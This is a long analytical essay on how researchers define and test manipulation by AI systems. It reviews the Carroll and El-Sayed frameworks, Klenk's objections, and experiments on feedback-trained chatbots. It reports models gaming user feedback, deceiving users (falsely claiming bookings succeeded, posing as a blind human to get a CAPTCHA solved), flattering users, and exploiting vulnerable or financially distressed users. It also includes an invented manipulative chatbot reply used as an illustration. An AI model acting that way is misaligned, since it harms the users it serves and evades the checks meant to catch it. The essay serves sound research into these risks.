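This analysis depends on drawing the right diagram. It is hard to say where a person's beliefs end and their preferences begin, and an AI system may not represent the world in those terms. Carroll and colleagues reported in 2023 that nobody had applied these diagrams to a language model. Incentives also don't fully determine whether a system manipulates people. A badly trained system may never discover the strategy its incentives reward, and a system with random settings could, with tiny probability, manipulate someone by accident. Carroll and colleagues still expect incentives to explain a significant portion of the manipulation that systems learn, and developers can change incentives.

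### Intent

Intent is meant to pick out the systems that reliably act on their incentives. Carroll and colleagues say a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They add that this definition implies nothing about minds or moral status.

The 2023 paper describes two precise definitions of intent. Under Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner's definition, roughly, a system intends an action if it performed the action, could have done something else, and expected no alternative to serve its goals better. Hal Ashton, one of the paper's authors, adapted the other definition from criminal law. Under his definition, a system intends a result if it has alternatives, can observe the result when it happens, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it.

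Both definitions require knowing what the system expects and values, but a language model doesn't store these separately where a researcher could look them up. A test of behaviour may be more practical. In other work, Kenton and co-authors define an agent roughly as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. Researchers could therefore change how users respond to flattery. If flattery stopped working and the chatbot switched to guilt, keeping its influence over users, that would look like planning. Højmark and colleagues later used similar logic in an experiment with planted beliefs about graders.

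Leaving intent out also causes a problem. Systems try things at random during training, and one random reply might be hidden, harmful and well rewarded. It would then count as manipulation on the other three criteria, even if the system never produced anything like it again. The traveller's misread timetable raised the same problem for DeepMind's definition. Carroll and colleagues consider a definition without intent too lax, but they also see no agreement on how to measure intent or how much of it to require. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, a blog post by the philosopher Michael Klenk, suggests a standard in between, which is to ask only whether the influence was accidental.

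### Covertness and Klenk's objection

Carroll and colleagues define covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of how an AI system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. The simplest way to measure it is to ask people. But people can be wrong about how a system works, and asking whether it influenced them nudges them towards saying yes. Researchers could instead measure how well people understand the system, for example by testing whether they can predict what it will do, though even the designers of a complex system might do badly on such a test.

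Defining covertness also requires deciding what people must be unaware of. They may not know how the system was trained, how it chooses its replies, or that a system is involved at all. Carroll and colleagues doubt that one answer would suit every context.

Under the 2023 account, a person who knows about the influence and meaningfully assents to it is persuaded, and a person who knows and does not assent is coerced. This leaves no room for open manipulation. It also fits badly with the definition of coercion the paper cites elsewhere, under which coercion leaves the target only one acceptable option. Someone who sees through a guilt trip, resents it and gives in anyway usually had other acceptable options.

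In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk (2022) argues against the hidden-influence account using cases in which the influence is in plain view. One is a guilt trip, taken from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a holiday in New York, and her father, who thinks the city is dangerous, spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She knows what he is doing, but feels guilty and cancels. In another case, from Moti Gorin, a worker openly plies a recovering alcoholic with drink because they are competing for the same promotion. Klenk adds the case of an online marketer who keeps seeing baby-product adverts as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She recognises them, and starts to doubt her decision not to have children.

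These examples will not convince everyone, because the case of the two workers closely resembles that of the friends with the martinis, which Susser and colleagues had already considered and declined to call manipulation. Klenk therefore adds a second argument that does not rely on intuitions about cases. If manipulation must be successfully hidden, a car salesman who slyly plays on a buyer's pride stops being a manipulator the moment the buyer notices. Whether he manipulated would depend on the buyer's alertness, or on luck. Requiring manipulation to be hidden would also suggest that victims who could have noticed are partly at fault, and that governments should educate the public instead of restraining the manipulators.

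Defenders of the hidden-influence account have several replies:

- They can say that manipulation is *attempted* hidden influence, so that a salesman who gets caught still counts. Klenk points out that Susser and colleagues explicitly require success. But they also speak of manipulative practices, which can be manipulative even when they fail, and this answers much of the complaint about luck. It does nothing for Janice, whose father hid nothing.
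- They can separate acting manipulatively from being manipulated, and say that hiddenness is needed only for the second. Klenk has some sympathy for this, but thinks the account was supposed to be about what manipulators do.
- They can insist that something is always concealed. Janice's father may be exaggerating his fear, for instance. Klenk answers that she would probably react the same way if he were sincere and had admitted his motive. *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?* credits Radim Bělohrad with the most sustained defence of the view that all manipulation is deception, a view that Klenk thinks the hidden-influence account implies.

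A survey by Muir, Dewdney and colleagues, *Social Influence across conversational contexts*, gives Klenk some unexpected support. They asked 164 people in the UK about techniques that people use on each other in conversation. Participants saw the persuasive techniques as covert and fairly harmless, and the manipulative or coercive ones as overt and harmful. This is nearly the opposite of what the hidden-influence account would suggest. Popular usage cannot settle what manipulation is, but even Klenk had granted that hiddenness captures the ordinary meaning of the word, and these answers cast doubt on that.

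If manipulation need not be hidden, something else has to distinguish it from coercion. Klenk proposes that manipulators disregard whether their method shows the target any reasons there may be to go along. Klenk first called this carelessness and later, in *Rethinking Manipulation*, indifference, because "careless" suggested laziness rather than scheming. The category is broad enough to include parents who distract a toddler instead of explaining, and possibly coercion too, so Klenk does not treat manipulation as wrong by definition. Klenk's account fits systems trained on approval fairly well, since a thumbs up counts the same whether or not the reply gave the user a reason. But the formal definition still requires the manipulator to have an aim, which brings back the problem of intent.

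### Harm when people change anyway

Carroll and colleagues want a definition that helps to prevent harmful manipulation, so they need a way to recognise harm. They start from a formula by Jonathan Richens and others, under which an action harms a person overall if she would have been better off without it. Applying it requires knowing what would have happened without the action.

Suppose support for a new tax among a chatbot's users rises 15 points over a month, from 40 to 55 percent. People's opinions also change without chatbots. If these users had read newspapers instead, support might have reached 50 percent, making the chatbot's effect 5 points. If they had followed no news, support might have reached 42 percent, making the effect 13 points. A randomised control group would measure the change that happens without the chatbot, but the researchers would still have to decide what that group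 does during the month.

In earlier work on recommenders, Carroll and others tried to estimate the "natural shifts" in people's preferences that would occur without a recommender. It is unclear what "without a recommender" means in practice, since the alternative could be random posts, the newest posts first, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all. Natural shifts are not necessarily good either, because people left to themselves may become more polarised. Somebody has to judge which changes are bad, and people will disagree about that judgement when it concerns political opinions.

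Counting all intentional influence as manipulation would avoid the judgement, but it would also condemn software that orders maths exercises so that pupils learn more. Such software is useless unless it changes what pupils believe. Carroll and colleagues see more promise in asking people what they want. A platform could ask users how much time they would like to spend on it next month, or whether they approve of a change after it has happened. But platforms have a commercial reason to ignore the first answer, and successful influence could itself produce the approval.

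They make the same point about changes that seem beneficial. Registering people as organ donors unless they opt out greatly increases the number of donors, largely because people don't bother to change the default. Some would call this harmless or even good manipulation, while others would say that bypassing people's deliberation is itself a harm.

### Testing the incentive argument

The paper also compares ways of studying manipulation, which differ in whether the system and the people are real or simulated. Simulating both avoids most of the ethical problems but makes the results less realistic. A year later, Williams, Carroll and colleagues simulated both in their experiments with the booking assistant and the therapy chatbot.

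The researchers trained Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on conversations with simulated users, who rated each conversation from 1 to 10. In every round, the top sixteenth of conversations stood in for a thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth for a thumbs down. The researchers trained the model towards the first group and away from the second, then repeated the process with the new model. They wrote about 128,000 opening situations in four settings: bookings, therapy, political questions, and advice on whether to try something risky such as gambling. On political questions, the model learned to agree strongly with users however extreme their views.

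The advice setting most closely resembles a causal influence diagram. Users who took the risk had a good experience and gave higher ratings later in the conversation, so the model's reply affected its reward through the user's action. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users took the risk. Williams and colleagues admit that it was unrealistic to give users good experiences after harmful choices.

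In the therapy setting, the researchers had described the exploitable users as gullible in their background notes, and wondered whether the word itself was giving them away. They ran further versions in which half of all users were exploitable:

- When the only difference was a favourite colour, red for exploitable users and blue for the others, the model learned to go by colour. It learned the harmful behaviour faster than when the notes said "gullible".
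- When both groups opened with identical messages, the model had to find out during the conversation whom it was talking to. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with exploitable users and in 20 percent of those with the rest.

The model could rely on any sign that predicted approval, so it did not need to recognise weakness itself. When the signs were poor, it misidentified some people and harmed them. The researchers found similar increases in harmful behaviour in three models from Google's Gemma 2 family, the largest of which was more than three times the size of the Llama model.

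Standard tests mostly missed the change. Scores for toxicity and sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, often barely moved. When only 2 percent of therapy users were exploitable, the scores no longer differed from the original model's. Adding safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to stop the behaviour. With the filter, the booking assistant stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded but learned to talk users out of booking, although the researchers had told the filtering model that hiding errors was deceptive.

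These results support one part of the incentive argument. Where an incentive existed, ordinary training taught the model to act on it, even though the model was almost entirely well behaved at the start. The part about longer horizons has less support. When Williams and colleagues trained over as many as ten steps, training became unstable, and they found no significantly greater harm than with one or two. All their results come from short exchanges, so none yet matches the behavior of the invented chatbot, which gives up approval on the first turn to gain it later.

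They also call the behaviour feedback *gaming* instead of tampering. Most of the simulated users already had a weakness, and the model exploited it without causing a lasting change in what the users wanted.

### Later evidence from real users

Williams and colleagues did not train on real users because it would have been expensive and ethically doubtful. For evidence about people, they cited *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which reported that training on human feedback made models better at convincing human judges but not more accurate.

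That support has since weakened. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found in the code that the stories were cut short in one of the two tasks, which was answering questions about a story. In 86 to 88 percent of cases, the shortened story lacked the information needed to answer the question. The model that scored the answers was not given the story either, so it could reward answers only for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the task with the full stories, a newer model and some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent and the misleading pattern disappeared. They reran only one version of this task and did not repeat the tests on people. They still accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they distinguish the feedback of paid raters, which Wen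 and colleagues studied, from that of a product's users.

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, made it flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward, which, combined with other changes, probably weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Because several things changed at once, the incident does not isolate the effect of user feedback. Testing failed much as it had in the simulations: most evaluations looked good, early users liked the model, and no test before release measured sycophancy.

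In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That could well reduce flattery. But recommender companies had already turned to long-term measures to reduce clickbait, and Carroll and colleagues had warned that this switch makes slower kinds of manipulation possible. In the example of the two chatbots, dependence earns more reward because more turns are counted.

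*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised test at Meta of a model trained partly to earn the heart emoji that users of the company's chatbot can attach to a reply. The test compared three versions on live traffic, with at least a million prompts each. The version trained most strongly to earn hearts received 28 percent more of them, from a base of about one message in a thousand, while its helpfulness score fell by 16 percent. Its tone also became more cheerful. People often send a heart as they leave, so the model learned to say goodbye for no reason, and the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 percent.

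This confirms that training exploits quirks in real people's feedback, but the quirk here was mild, and a model that keeps ending conversations is unlikely to build dependence. Han and colleagues also kept separate rewards for safety and helpfulness, which the simulations lacked. They did not report whether the model treated vulnerable users differently, which would matter most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where heart reactions rose most.

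A system can also single out vulnerable people without any such reward in training. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) first asked 15 models to choose between two options for a customer, then told each model to promote the one it had not chosen. An airline's assistant normally recommended a $420 refund over a $150 voucher. When told to promote the voucher, it used the customer's shortage of money as a reason to take it. Fourteen models pushed the company's choice, and 12 of them exploited distress or money trouble that the customer had mentioned. One model, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed the company's choice in at most 2.1 percent of its replies. In the nine models with downloadable weights, exploitation was 10.4 percentage points more common when the customer said that money was extremely tight than when the customer said it was no issue. Removing the reward for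 approval would not have prevented this exploitation, because the goal came from a sentence in the company's instructions. The customers were fictional, so the experiment did not test whether real people would give in.

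## The 2024 definitions: manipulation, process harm and outcome harm

In April 2024, El-Sayed and colleagues chose among the possible parts of a definition, which Carroll and colleagues had described without choosing. Their team of 20 had more varied backgrounds than the groups that wrote the 2021 and 2023 accounts. The philosophers included Daniel Susser, who had helped write the hidden-influence account, and Shannon Vallor of the University of Edinburgh. The safety researchers included Zachary Kenton and Tom Everitt, who had co-written DeepMind's 2021 definition, and Toby Shevlane, who had led a 2023 proposal to test new models for dangerous abilities. Zaria Jalan worked at Jigsaw, a Google unit that makes software for moderating online discussion and had built programs to detect fearmongering and scapegoating. Matija Franklin of University College London had co-written a paper on how EU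 law should define manipulation by AI. Fourteen of the 20 worked at Google DeepMind, and the team concentrated on what developers could do themselves.

### Coercion, exploitation and persuasion

El-Sayed and colleagues divide influence into coercion, exploitation and persuasion. Coercion means giving people incentives they cannot resist, such as escape from a threatened injury. Exploitation means taking unjust advantage of someone's circumstances for one's own gain, whether or not the victim ends up worse off. Persuasion is influence that a person could in theory resist. It can be rational or manipulative, and deception is a special case of manipulation.

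The team set exploitation and physical coercion aside because in 2024 they considered such abilities in AI systems largely hypothetical. For exploitation, that judgement is now out of date, since the models in Jiang and colleagues' experiment used fictional customers' money troubles against them. The line between exploitation and manipulation was also never sharp. The team's own example of exploitation is an AI that takes advantage of a user's poor command of a language to manipulate them.

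### The conditions for a manipulative output

El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulative outputs, meaning pieces of text that a model produces. An output is manipulative if it meets three conditions:

1. The way the system produces and delivers it is likely to convince people to form, strengthen or change a belief, preference or behaviour.
2. It works by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics, or by misrepresenting information.
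3. It is likely to undermine the autonomy, quality or integrity of people's decision-making.

A rationally persuasive output also meets the first condition, but it works by giving people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence.

The first condition requires only that the output be likely to convince, so a developer can assess a reply before anyone has read it. This solves a problem with the 2021 definition, which applied only if the attempt succeeded. The word "strengthen" means that the definition also covers flattery of opinions a user already holds. But El-Sayed and colleagues don't specify whom the output must be likely to convince. They acknowledge that age, mental health and knowledge of the subject all affect how easily people are persuaded, and a message that would sway a lonely teenager may not sway most adults. The definition also covers text that one person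 has a model write and then sends unchanged to another, but not general advice on how to be persuasive.

The second condition depends on what it means to exploit a heuristic. A heuristic is a mental shortcut, such as giving a loss more weight than an equal gain, and a cognitive bias is a predictable error that comes from relying on one. Shortcuts often work well, as when someone asked which of two foreign cities is larger picks the one she has heard of. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out that relying on recognition is rational as long as recognition correlates with what one wants to know. An output that appeals to a shortcut may therefore help someone decide well, so the third condition has to separate the harmful cases from the rest.

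That condition lists autonomy, quality and integrity, joined by "and/or", without defining each one, and they can conflict. Suppose a hospital has its chatbot tell patients that an operation has a 90 percent survival rate because they accept it more readily than if told it has a 10 percent death rate. For a patient who needs the operation, this wording may improve her decision while reducing her autonomy. On a strict reading of the definition, it is manipulation, because damage to autonomy is enough.

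The gruesome picture on a cigarette packet is less likely to count as manipulation under El-Sayed and colleagues' 2024 definition than under Kenton and colleagues' 2021 definition. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that emotions can carry relevant information, so a frightening picture that gives smokers an accurate sense of the danger need not undermine their decisions. Nagging and peer pressure are harder to classify. They need not involve a bias or a false statement, and the 2024 definition lacks the separate clause on pressure that covered them in 2021. However, El-Sayed and colleagues' later list of manipulative tactics includes threats and social pressure, so it is wider than their definition.

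### Intent, covertness and benefit

El-Sayed and colleagues quote a definition from *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* in which the manipulator acts "intentionally and covertly". Their own definition keeps the mention of exploiting weaknesses but omits both adverbs. It also omits Kenton and colleagues' condition that the agent must benefit.

| Condition | *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* | Kenton and colleagues | El-Sayed and colleagues |
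|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Hidden from the target | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Benefit to the manipulator | Not required | Required | Not required |
| Effect on the target | Required | Required | A likely effect is enough |

In a footnote, they mention Klenk's counterexamples on covertness and add that covertness is still important in many accounts. Another footnote contrasts coercion, which is open, with manipulation, which "relies on covert tactics". They seem to still think of manipulation as typically hidden, even though they leave hiddenness out of the test. They give no reason for omitting intent, but omitting it means they don't have to decide whether a language model can have intentions.

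Dropping the benefit condition makes it harder to separate manipulation from error, which was the condition's purpose. When a model misreads a timetable, its statement misrepresents the facts, is likely to convince the traveller, and will make her decision worse. Unless "misrepresenting" means more than getting a fact wrong, this mistake is manipulation under the 2024 definition. Engineers also have one less reason to examine the training reward. However, the newer definition works for a model that is following a company's instructions, where the company benefits and the model's reward need not change.

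Descriptions of manipulation soon included intent again. VentureBeat's coverage of the paper said that the underlying intent separates rational persuasion from manipulation. *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) adopts the idea of process harm but keeps the older wording, "intentionally and covertly", in its definition of manipulation. Even Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), a team that included El-Sayed, described manipulation in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* as deliberately circumventing or weakening a person's capacity to reason. Without some reference to intent, it is hard to say how manipulation differs from bad information.

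### Process harm and outcome harm

Outcome harm follows from what a person comes to believe or do. Process harm comes from the way the person was influenced, when that influence bypasses their reasoning, works against it or exploits its weak points. El-Sayed and colleagues include an example of outcome harm without process harm, in which an AI system gives someone good reasons to eat more healthily and the person develops an eating disorder. According to a table in the paper, rational persuasion and manipulation can both lead to outcome harm, but only manipulation causes process harm.

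The idea of process harm comes from moral philosophy, where many people regard manipulation as a *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that it always counts against an action but can be outweighed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is hidden. On the *pro tanto* view, the interrogator was right to do it, but honest means would have been better if they had been available.

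A wrong is not always a harm. Someone manipulated into a good decision is no worse off, and so is not harmed under the test that Carroll and colleagues used, unless making up her own mind is itself part of being well off. Many philosophers would say that it is, but this is a claim about what is good for people, and calling the wrong "process harm" assumes it without argument. The new name is still useful in practice, because it adds the philosophers' complaint to the harms that a company's safety staff try to measure and reduce.

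The table also lists manipulation as doing process harm, but the definition requires only that damage to decision-making be *likely*. If a user recognises a false claim of urgency and compares prices as she had planned, her decision-making has not been damaged. The message arguably still failed to respect her, but that is a different complaint. Klenk and Hancock (2019) demanded empirical evidence in their reply to Susser and his co-authors, and that demand applies equally to the "yes" in the table.

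An appendix to the paper sorts harms from AI persuasion into eight kinds: economic, physical, environmental, psychological, sociocultural, political, privacy and autonomy harm. In the economic example, a mental health chatbot persuades a user to avoid public places to reduce their anxiety attacks, and the user eventually gives up their job. In the political example, a chatbot meant to match people with parties persuades a user to vote for a candidate who campaigned against one of the user's core values. In the environmental example, an AI manipulates a farming community into using an unsafe pesticide.

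Autonomy harm overlaps with process harm, which El-Sayed and colleagues also describe as harm to autonomy. In their example of autonomy harm, an AI manipulates people into relying on it for important choices about jobs and partners, until they know less about their own circumstances, judge them less well and lose the inclination to try. The example suggests that autonomy harm is a lasting loss of ability, whereas process harm concerns a single decision. A person could also lose this ability without being manipulated, by taking good advice for years.

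### Why the team concentrated on process

El-Sayed and colleagues give five reasons for concentrating on process harm: the nature of the interaction, consensus, tractability, "double impact" and neglectedness.

Chatbots can adjust their approach to a user's responses over long periods, changing someone's mind in steps too small to notice. This is a good reason to worry about persuasion by AI, but a weaker reason to concentrate on process, at least under a definition that applies to outputs. If a companion chatbot slowly turns someone against their friends over six months, a reviewer might find nothing wrong with any one of its replies and would have to judge the whole history.

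The appeal to consensus is more doubtful. El-Sayed and colleagues say that process harms are less open to dispute than some outcome harms, and their example is fair. Persuading users to count calories may help one person and endanger another who is already underweight, so people will disagree about whether the outcome is harmful. They are more likely to agree that a chatbot shouldn't shame anyone into it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes considerable disagreement about manipulation itself. Shlomo Cohen argues that it isn't even typically bad, because people constantly use non-rational influence to calm someone's nerves or smooth over an awkward moment. Sophie Gibert thinks that manipulation is never wrong as such, and that the wrongful cases violate some other right. Philosophers also disagree about which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative. The consensus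 probably holds for gaslighting, which means making a person doubt their own grasp of reality, but it does not extend to the hospital chatbot's survival rate.

Tractability is the most convincing of the five. A user's health or finances may take months to change, and may change for many reasons besides the chatbot, while a developer can read the chatbot's replies before release. But the third condition of the definition concerns the effect on a person's decision-making, which nobody can observe in a reply. A developer who counts appeals to guilt is therefore measuring a sign of process harm, and somebody has to show that the sign is reliable.

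In 2024, it was fair to say that process harm was neglected. Companies' rules mostly banned content, such as text encouraging self-harm, based on its likely result rather than the method it used. This is somewhat less true now. Akbulut and colleagues note that several developers now mention manipulation or related behaviour in the documents they publish about their models, and Google DeepMind released results on it with Gemini 3 in 2025.

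### Testing the claim of double impact

The remaining reason is double impact. El-Sayed and colleagues argue that manipulation makes people less able to reach a well-informed choice, and so more likely to make one that is bad for them. If so, a developer who reduces process harm will also reduce many outcome harms.

The argument is plausible because sound evidence tends to favour good options, whereas a trick works equally well for good and bad ones. Whether manipulation leads to worse choices overall therefore depends on what the manipulator recommends. The table below uses invented figures to show the share of people who choose the better of two savings plans for them.

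| Assistant's method | Recommends the better plan | Recommends the worse plan |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence only | 80% | 55% |
| Manipulation | 85% | 30% |

If half of all recommendations are bad, 67.5 percent of people choose well with the honest assistant and 57.5 percent with the manipulative one, as the claim of double impact predicts. If the share of bad recommendations is *p*, the percentage who choose well is 80 − 25*p* with the honest assistant and 85 − 55*p* with the manipulative one. The two are equal when *p* is one sixth. When *p* is lower, more people choose well with the manipulative assistant, even though it causes process harm every time.

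An experiment could replace these figures with measured ones. Researchers would choose a decision in which one option is better by the participants' own standards. They would randomly assign people to an honest assistant, a manipulative one or none, and randomize which option the assistant recommended. The results would support the claim if the manipulative group chose well much less often, especially when the assistant recommended the worse option, and would count against it if that group did as well or better. Records of ordinary conversations could not settle the question, because a model might use manipulative tactics mainly with people who were already resisting it.

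In a related 2026 experiment, Akbulut and colleagues found that a higher rate of manipulative cues was not consistently associated with more success in changing people's beliefs or behaviour, and that appeals to guilt or fear were associated with less success. This weakens the simplest version of the claim, in which every manipulative tactic adds to the effect. But the experiment measured whether people moved towards the position the model was promoting, which they could do and still choose well.

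### Whether good arguments can do process harm

In their table, El-Sayed and colleagues enter "No" for process harm from rational persuasion. They add in a note that if a listener cannot follow an argument because it is in a foreign language or full of technical terms, it is manipulation disguised as rational persuasion. This is a sensible way to treat a chatbot that overwhelms a customer with financial jargon. It also makes the "No" hard to dispute, because an argument that damages someone's decision-making no longer counts as rational persuasion.

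Selective truth raises the same problem. A chatbot could give a voter six accurate, relevant facts in favour of a new tax and leave out four against it. The message appears to meet the definition of rational persuasion, which does not require *all* the relevant facts. But El-Sayed and colleagues also list cherry-picking among the ways a model can steer a choice, and they say that concealing the most relevant information can be manipulative. To classify the message, a reviewer has to know what the chatbot left out, which the message does not show.

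Other cases are harder to reclassify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who keeps offering rational arguments to a person who has the right to decide for themselves and has made clear that they don't want to hear any more. The arguments may be good, and according to the article it is doubtful that this is manipulation, but the process is still objectionable. A language model could do the same thing, giving a new and accurate answer to every doubt until the user gave in from exhaustion. The table has no category for this problem if none of the arguments is flawed. Akbulut and colleagues later treated the question of when rational persuasion causes harm as outside the scope of their work.

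The table is also of little help with the concern that an AI could persuade its operator to give it more freedom. If the AI used sound arguments, El-Sayed and colleagues could count the result as outcome harm, but a programme that looks for process harm would not flag the conversation.

### Persuasion that is partly manipulative

El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is "hard to sustain in practice". A single message can meet both definitions. In their example, a fitness coach who wants a client to exercise more explains the proven health benefits while also shaming the client about their body.

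The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the distinction between harmful manipulation and legitimate influence contentious in practice, because researchers still disagree about how to draw it. The report's description of manipulation includes the target's lack of full awareness or understanding, which the 2024 definition left out.

A developer may not need to decide whether a whole conversation is manipulative. The philosopher Anne Barnhill, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests that for many practical purposes it is more useful to identify the feature that prompted the charge of manipulation and ask whether that kind of influence is objectionable. With the fitness coach, that feature is the shaming, and a developer can object to it without judging the coach's advice as a whole. The team took a similar approach when they broke persuasion into mechanisms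 and ranked these by risk of process harm.

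## The 2024 map of persuasion mechanisms and its proposed safeguards

Developers need more than a good definition of manipulation to know what to look for in a chatbot's replies, so El-Sayed and colleagues identified six mechanisms, or psychological routes, by which an AI system persuades. They also listed 37 model features that contribute to these mechanisms. Flattery, for instance, is a feature that helps a model build trust. They drew the mechanisms from a review of published research and from workshops with academics in fields including philosophy, linguistics, neuroscience and economics. They kept only those that the literature clearly linked to persuasion, and they call the list a starting point.

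This method favours whatever researchers had already studied, and by early 2024 they had studied persuasion by people for far longer than persuasion by language models. Much of the evidence behind the map comes from studies of people influencing each other, or of robots and older computer programs. The paper is about text, but six of the features cannot occur in text. Five need a body or an on-screen figure, and the sixth, tone of voice, needs speech.

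### The six mechanisms

Trust and rapport make people more willing to go along with a request. Praise contributes to them. In 1997, B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass reported that, under some conditions, people thought better of their dealings with a computer when it flattered them. Appeals to shared interests also contribute. The psychologist Robert Cialdini had described how this works between people, but El-Sayed and colleagues only hypothesise that a model could gain trust faster by pretending to share a user's interests. Larger language models agreed with users more often, even about wrong sums, which shows that models can be sycophantic but not that sycophancy makes people easier to persuade.

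Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits to something nonhuman. A chatbot encourages it by calling itself "I", which suggests an inner life, or by using a human name or a job title such as "tutor". It can also simulate emotion, though the effect depends on which emotion people feel in response. Research on people suggests that guilt makes them more likely to agree, whereas anger sometimes makes them argue back. Much of the remaining evidence comes from studies of robots, whose touch, for example, can lower signs of stress such as heart rate.

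*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) has since counted human-like behaviours in four systems. One model played the user in hundreds of five-turn conversations with each system, and three other models labelled the replies. To check the labels, the researchers compared the impressions of 1,101 people who had talked to either a very human-like system or a less human-like one. This comparison tests whether people perceive a system as human-like, but not whether the system persuades them.

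Personalisation fits a message to its recipient. A model can remember what a user said earlier, avoid facts that contradict the user's views, or adapt to the user's personality, for example by sending frightening messages to an anxious person. The main evidence in the 2024 paper comes from nutrition education, where advice tailored by computer to people's habits and beliefs worked better than general advice. Results for language models conflict. Akbulut and colleagues cite one study in which messages tailored to psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive, and another in which personalisation had only small effects.

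More of the evidence for deception and lack of transparency comes from language models. This mechanism includes false authority, as when a model states nonsense with an expert's confidence, as well as misrepresenting its identity and hiding its real goals. As an example of misrepresented identity, in a test that OpenAI reported in 2023, a model led a person to believe it was a visually impaired human so that the person would solve a CAPTCHA for it, a puzzle meant to keep programs out of websites. The team left covertness out of their definition of manipulation but included it here as part of a mechanism.

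Manipulative strategies include guilt, fearmongering, gaslighting, scapegoating and turning "us" against "them". Fearmongering can involve mentioning a minor danger repeatedly until it seems large, or presenting isolated incidents as a trend. Most of the evidence comes from research on people. For example, people tend to comply with an appeal to guilt because they expect to feel guilty if they refuse. The team had to adapt some strategies to machines. A chatbot cannot belong to someone's group of friends, so the team replaced peer pressure with "social conformity pressure", the suggestion that a user's friends, or most people, would disapprove. Seven of the eight cues that Akbulut and colleagues later counted correspond to strategies in this group.

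The last mechanism is alteration of the choice environment, or arranging options to influence a decision. One feature is anchoring, in which the first figure or suggestion people see influences their later judgement too much. If a user asks a chatbot for the most important political questions, its answer may shape everything the user considers next. A decoy is a third option that makes one of the other two look better. Reference-point framing presents the same outcome as a gain or a loss, depending on what it is compared with. The evidence comes mainly from studies in psychology and behavioural science of how people choose.

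### A reply from a savings app

In an invented example, a man tells a savings app's chatbot that he wants to cancel his £12-a-month subscription. The chatbot replies with six sentences, each of which fits a different persuasion mechanism.

| Sentence in the reply | Feature | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| "You've been so disciplined this year." | Praise | Trust and rapport |
| "I'd be sad to see you go." | Simulated emotion | Anthropomorphism |
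| "In March you told me you were worried about the rent." | Remembered information | Personalisation |
| "Our experts find that most people who cancel are in debt within a year." | False authority, if the experts found no such thing | Deception and lack of transparency |
| "Think how your family would feel." | Appeal to guilt | Manipulative strategies |
| "Switch to the yearly plan at £99 and you'll save £45." | Reference-point framing | Alteration of the choice environment |

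The yearly plan saves £45 compared with twelve monthly payments, which come to £144. But the man asked to cancel, and the plan costs him £99 more than cancelling would.

Some of these labels are debatable. "I'd be sad to see you go" is also a statement about a relationship, which the team lists under trust and rapport. It could also be an appeal to guilt, and it is false if the system has no feelings. El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that features overlap and say they placed each one where it seemed to fit best, for simplicity. That is reasonable in an explanation, but two reviewers counting features in the same reply could reach different totals.

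The sentence about debt is also hard to label because a reviewer cannot tell from the reply alone whether the experts really found this. If they did, the sentence may give the man a relevant fact. The sentence about the rent is harmless in itself, but it makes the warning about debt more frightening. El-Sayed and colleagues expected such combinations to affect the risk and left them for later research. The labels are still useful to a developer, who could remove the invented finding and the appeal to guilt while keeping the price of the yearly plan.

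### How the team ranked the mechanisms

El-Sayed and colleagues ranked the mechanisms by how likely they are to cause process harm, which is the harm manipulation does to a person's decision-making regardless of the outcome. They believed they could judge this without knowing the context in which people would use a system.

| Risk | Mechanism | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Deception and lack of transparency | It always gets round a person's rational decision-making |
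| Higher | Manipulative strategies | Their main purpose is to bypass reasoning |
| Intermediate | Anthropomorphism | It does harm if people believe the model is human, but a human-like assistant can still give them facts |
| Intermediate | Trust and rapport | They help sound arguments as well as manipulation, but a show of feeling may deceive |
| Intermediate | Alteration of the choice environment | Every conversation has to arrange information somehow, but some arrangements hide what matters most |
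| Lower | Personalisation | Choosing reasons that matter to a person does not reduce their autonomy |

The paper illustrates its low ranking of personalisation with a choice between a train and a car. A chatbot could give each traveller a relevant reason to take the train, mentioning its speed to one in a hurry and its lower emissions to one who worries about the climate. The paper calls the ordering "not an exact science", invites others to challenge it, and uses it only to decide which safeguards to develop first.

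The team defines deception as a form of manipulation and process harm as something only manipulation causes, and these definitions largely determine the top of the ranking. The other four mechanisms can make either an honest argument or a trick more effective. The ranking therefore separates manipulative tactics from conditions that strengthen any attempt to persuade, and it is not based on measurements of harm.

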